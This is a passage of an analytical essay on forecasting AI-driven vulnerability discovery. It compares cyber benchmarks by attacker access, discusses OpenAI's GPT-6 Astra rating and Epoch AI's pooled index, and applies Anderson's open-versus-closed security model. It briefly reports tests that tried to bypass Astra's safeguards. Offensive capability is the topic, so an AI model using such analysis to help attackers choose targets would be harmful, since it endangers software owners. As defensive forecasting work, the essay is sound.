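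Sandbox Bench is also fairly well protected against contamination, because all but one of the flaws in it were zero-days. Astra succeeded on four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs), five of the 14 file readers, and one of the three proxies that control outgoing network traffic. These groups are small, but every target came with source code, so differences in access can't explain the gaps in success rate between them.

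The framework requires success on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two in its supervised tests. Irregular tested far more targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may be compatible, since OpenAI's tests allowed web access and many helper agents, while Irregular's ran without the public internet. OpenAI and Irregular may also define "hardened" differently.

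Evidence about hosted services was thinner. Irregular reported a flaw that let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used cloud database, but it is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether the model had the database's code. OpenAI had also retired CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites that it ran without source code, because scores were too close to the maximum. It did not replace it with another public benchmark of that kind. The Zero Energy results, published three months after the rating, added evidence about attacks from inside a network.

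The evidence for the rating is therefore strongest for software whose source code attackers can read. SRE-Bench makes the rating plausible for compiled products too, although that benchmark tests understanding rather than vulnerability discovery. The tests don't support planners reading "Critical" as an equal warning for browsers, routers and private websites.

### Which targets each access level exposes

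Access levels matter in a forecast because they correspond roughly to different kinds of target:

| Access level | Typical targets | What an attacker can practise on |
|---|---|---|
| Source-available auditing | Open-source components, such as browser engines, operating-system kernels and video libraries | The source code and a private copy |
| Binary-only reverse engineering | Shipped products, such as commercial programs, phones, routers and industrial equipment | A bought or downloaded copy |
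| Remote black-box probing | Hosted services, such as a bank's website or an online booking system | The live service |

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes three catastrophic scenarios with different targets. The first is a self-spreading attack on widely used software, which could begin with public code or a copy of a commercial product. The second is disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure. Much of that equipment runs closed software, so an attacker may need to buy a device and study its firmware. The third is a major intrusion into international finance, where banks run private software that outsiders can reach only over a network, if at all.

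A score from a test where the model had the source code is most useful for the first scenario and least useful for the last. But private services often contain public components, so a forecaster should list the known components as well as the service itself, then estimate how many of their flaws an outsider could trigger.

The number of flaws found is also a poor indicator of how many systems each one affects. A flaw in a popular router may affect every owner, while a flaw in a hotel's private booking system affects only that hotel. But the hotel can fix its one copy immediately, whereas a router fix requires every owner to install an update.

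### Exploited zero-days in closed-source products

One way to check whether tests match real threats is to compare the access they give the model with the access attackers have to the software they exploit. Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, which is a useful starting point, but the count needs to be divided into open-source and closed-source products.

Vals AI's figure of 46.5% for exploited vulnerabilities in software from closed-source vendors allows a rough estimate. If the same share applied to Google's count, about 42 of the 90 zero-days would have been in closed-source products:

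90 × 0.465 ≈ 42

Even if the 90 were a random sample from the same population, chance alone could easily produce any count from about 33 to 51. They are not a random sample from that population, because the catalogue behind the 46.5% covers several years and includes N-days, while Google counted one year of zero-days.

How the catalogue's entries are sorted could also raise or lower the estimate. A company that publishes some of its code may sell other products as binaries, and a count by vendor could miss those. A flaw in a closed product may also be in an open-source component that anyone could have read. The count would be 27 if the true share were 30%, and 63 if it were 70%.

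Closed products account for a substantial part of the total over this whole range, so a forecast based only on source-code tests would assume access that many attackers probably didn't have. The forecast would not necessarily be too high, because attackers were finding flaws in closed products before models could help. But the forecaster would need binary-only results to estimate how much a new model adds.

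Google's count covers only zero-days that somebody noticed, and it probably underrepresents hosted services. The owner of a hosted service can fix a flaw without asking customers to update, and so has less reason to publish it.

### Why N-days and stolen passwords limit the forecast

Even a perfect measure of vulnerability discovery would predict only some break-ins. N-days made up most of the exploited vulnerabilities in the analysis TechRadar reported, and attackers don't have to discover these flaws because they are already public. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists credential theft among the ways AI can help attackers, and weak access controls among the long-standing problems that defenders need to fix.

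Suppose attackers make 100 break-ins a year: 50 with stolen passwords, 40 with N-days and 10 with zero-days. If a model doubles the supply of zero-days, and attackers use the new ones as often as the old, the total rises to 110. If a different model instead helps attackers exploit N-days on 50% more systems, the total rises from 100 to 120, even though that model finds no new flaws and would score zero on a discovery test.

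These numbers understate the danger of zero-days if attackers save them for the most valuable targets. They also count the three routes separately, although an intruder may use a stolen password to enter a network and a zero-day to gain control of it. Still, a forecaster needs to know how attackers get in before turning a discovery score into an estimate of break-ins.

Discovery also creates N-days, because some customers are slow to install each fix. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 catalogued vulnerabilities in April 2026 and 118 in May, then 571 in June and 622 in July. Companies that test each update before installing it have much more work, and attackers have more flaws to choose from in the meantime.

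Reporting can be a bottleneck too. At the same conference, Yan Shoshitaishvili described how a team at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models. The team found about 300 flaws at first, about 600 after improving its workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on properties of known vulnerabilities. It could not write detailed reports and propose fixes as fast as it found flaws. Until maintainers receive a report of a flaw, it remains a zero-day that somebody else could find.

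The Arizona result also shows the risk of basing a forecast on a single test. The team more than tripled its count without gaining any new access to Linux, whose code is public. A forecaster relying on the first result would have badly underestimated what the same generation of models could do with a better scaffold and more training.

### What a pooled index hides

Planners often want one number that shows how quickly AI is improving. Epoch AI combined its collection of cyber benchmarks into an index called Cyber-ECI, a specialised version of its general measure of AI ability. The index puts models that took different tests on one scale, so planners can compare them and plot them over time.

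Epoch AI estimates that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which explains part of the public disagreement about whether Anthropic's model was a major advance.

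The index is a good summary of progress across its tests, but those tests give models very different access:

| Access at the start | Tests in the index |
|---|---|
| Source code | CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench (smart contracts) |
| Network connection without source code | CVE-Bench as OpenAI runs it, AISI's and OpenAI's cyber ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Different for each puzzle | AISI's and OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, Cybench, InterCode-CTF |
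| No target to search | NL2Bash (turning English into computer commands), CTI-REALM (writing rules to detect attacks) |
| Unclear | XBOW's web benchmark |

None of the tests is devoted to binary-only reverse engineering, although some capture-the-flag puzzles involve it. A large improvement at that access level could therefore have little effect on the index.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's ranges, and models receive source code in all of these except the ranges. Newer tests also have more influence at the top of the scale, because the best models already score near the maximum on many older ones. Epoch AI credits ExploitBench and ExploitGym with revealing the large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Differences between the best models on the index may therefore mainly reflect how well they exploit known flaws when given the source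 code.

Pooling also requires an estimate of the highest possible score on each test. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities in the test allow an attacker to run code under the default settings, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. Mythos Preview's 157 successes then count as 27% of the achievable total instead of 17% of all tasks.

That correction makes sense for comparing models, but a forecaster needs the uncorrected rate, because targets that no attacker can exploit are still part of the population. The maximum also depends on access, since a flaw visible in the source code may be impossible to trigger from outside.

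A time horizon is another way to summarise ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Lyptus Research studies time horizons in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI took its InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash results from that work. A common way to calculate a horizon is to fit a curve such as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

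Time horizons can account for access better than a plain average can, if the experts and the model work under the same conditions. Suppose an expert needs one hour to find the guest book's flaw in the source code and eight hours to find it in the binary. The curve predicts that the model will have an 80% success rate with the source code and 33% with the binary. If the evaluator timed experts only with the source code, the curve would predict 80% in both cases.

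This approach assumes that losing the source code slows people and models equally. The SRE-Bench results on compiler optimisation give reason to doubt this, because human times could overstate how hard optimised binaries are for the strongest models. Separate horizons for each access level would show whether this happens, while a single horizon that mixes puzzles, ranges and command-writing exercises can't.

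### A forecast with separate rates

An invented example shows how much pooling can matter. A forecaster has 100 targets and wants to know how many of them a model will find a serious flaw in, given a fixed budget for each. Forty of the targets are open-source components, 40 are products available only as binaries, and 20 are hosted services. The model succeeds on 50% of the tasks in a test suite made up mostly of source-code tasks.

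| Success rates used | Open (40) | Binary-only (40) | Hosted (20) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate of 50% for every target | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Separate rates of 50%, 25% and 5% | 20 | 10 | 1 | 31 |
| Binary-only rate raised to 45% | 20 | 18 | 1 | 39 |

The pooled rate predicts 19 more successes than the separate rates do. It is accurate only for the open-source components, which the tests resemble.

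The pooled score could also hide a large change. Suppose binary-only tasks make up a tenth of the test suite. If the model's success rate on them rises from 25% to 45%, its overall score rises by only two points, but the forecast rises by about a quarter, from 31 to 39. A jump of that size is realistic, given how quickly SRE-Bench scores rose in 2026.

The totals also help to decide what to measure next. Five extra percentage points on the binary-only rate add two expected successes, while five points on the hosted rate add one. Better binary-only tests are therefore more useful for predicting the number of vulnerable targets. But if a successful attack on a hosted service does ten times as much damage as one on any other target, the expected damage is 140 units with the pooled rate and only 40 with the separate rates of 50%, 25% and 5%. In that case, an error in the hosted rate matters far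 more than an equal error in the binary-only rate.

A low expected number can still mean a high chance of trouble. If the model has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in each of the 20 hosted services, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it finds one in at least one service is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Each service's owner faces a 5% risk, but an attacker who would be satisfied with any of the 20 services has good odds. Those odds assume that the model's success on one service is independent of its success on the others. If all 20 use the same component, the model may find a way into many of them or none.

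Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty about remote attacks. A model that fails all 20 tasks in a remote test could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, or almost three expected successes across 20 hosted services. A forecaster should include that range in the total instead of entering zero.

All of these figures describe discovery within a fixed budget. A forecaster predicting break-ins would also have to estimate how many flaws attackers can exploit, how many defenders will fix first, and how many attackers can use the model without its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate reduces the threat from ordinary accounts but not from attackers who use a different model.

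### When only the defender has the source code

Defenders can search for flaws with the same models as attackers, and they sometimes have better access to the target. Publishing source code helps both sides find flaws. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions these effects cancel out, leaving open and closed systems equally secure.

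Anderson's argument begins with a program that developers test at random, fixing every flaw they find. Suppose flaw i appears in any one test with probability p_i. The chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−p_i t). The expected number of flaws that the next test will expose is therefore

R(t) = Σ p_i e^(−p_i t) ≈ K / t

where K is a constant for the program. The contribution of any single flaw eventually falls much faster than K/t. But a large program has flaws of many different difficulties, and as the developers remove the easy ones, harder ones make up more of what remains. The approximation works when the flaws are spread evenly across these difficulties, with about as many that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000.

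Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every test λ times less effective. The developers' t tests remove only as many flaws as t/λ tests would have removed with the code. More flaws remain, so a fully effective test would expose them at a rate of λK/t. The attackers' tests are λ times less effective too, which brings the rate at which they find flaws back to

(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

This is the same rate as with open code. Anderson presented it as an ideal case and discussed several ways real systems depart from it.

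The result depends on both sides losing the same access. A vendor that sells a closed product keeps the source code, so its own tests lose nothing. With separate penalties for defenders (λ_D) and attackers (λ_A), the attackers' rate becomes

(λ_D / λ_A) × K/t

If missing source code makes tests four times less effective, the possible outcomes are:

| Who has the source code | λ_D | λ_A | Rate at which attackers find flaws |
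|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | K/t |
| Neither side | 4 | 4 | K/t |
| Only the defender | 1 | 4 | 0.25 × K/t |
| Only the attacker | 4 | 1 | 4 × K/t |

A vendor that searches its private code thoroughly can therefore gain an advantage. A customer who checks a closed product without the vendor's help doesn't get this advantage, and is even worse off if the source code has leaked to attackers.

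Better models can reduce the vendor's advantage. If a new model lowers the attackers' penalty from 4 to 1.25, their rate more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.8 times K/t. This could happen even if the model gets the same score as its predecessor on every source-code test. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench suggest that the penalty for binaries is shrinking, though they don't measure it directly. Hosted services keep more of their protection, because attackers can't get a private copy and each test may alert the owner.

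Under the same formula, if a vendor doubles its number of effective tests before attackers get a comparable model, it halves the rate at which those attackers will find flaws. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" for a similar reason, and expects the advantage to be temporary. Exclusive access helps a vendor only if it searches, and some of the devices in Forescout's study no longer have a vendor to do the searching.

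Anderson's calculation also assumes that a flaw disappears when a tester finds it. In practice, the vendor's fix removes it only from copies that customers update.
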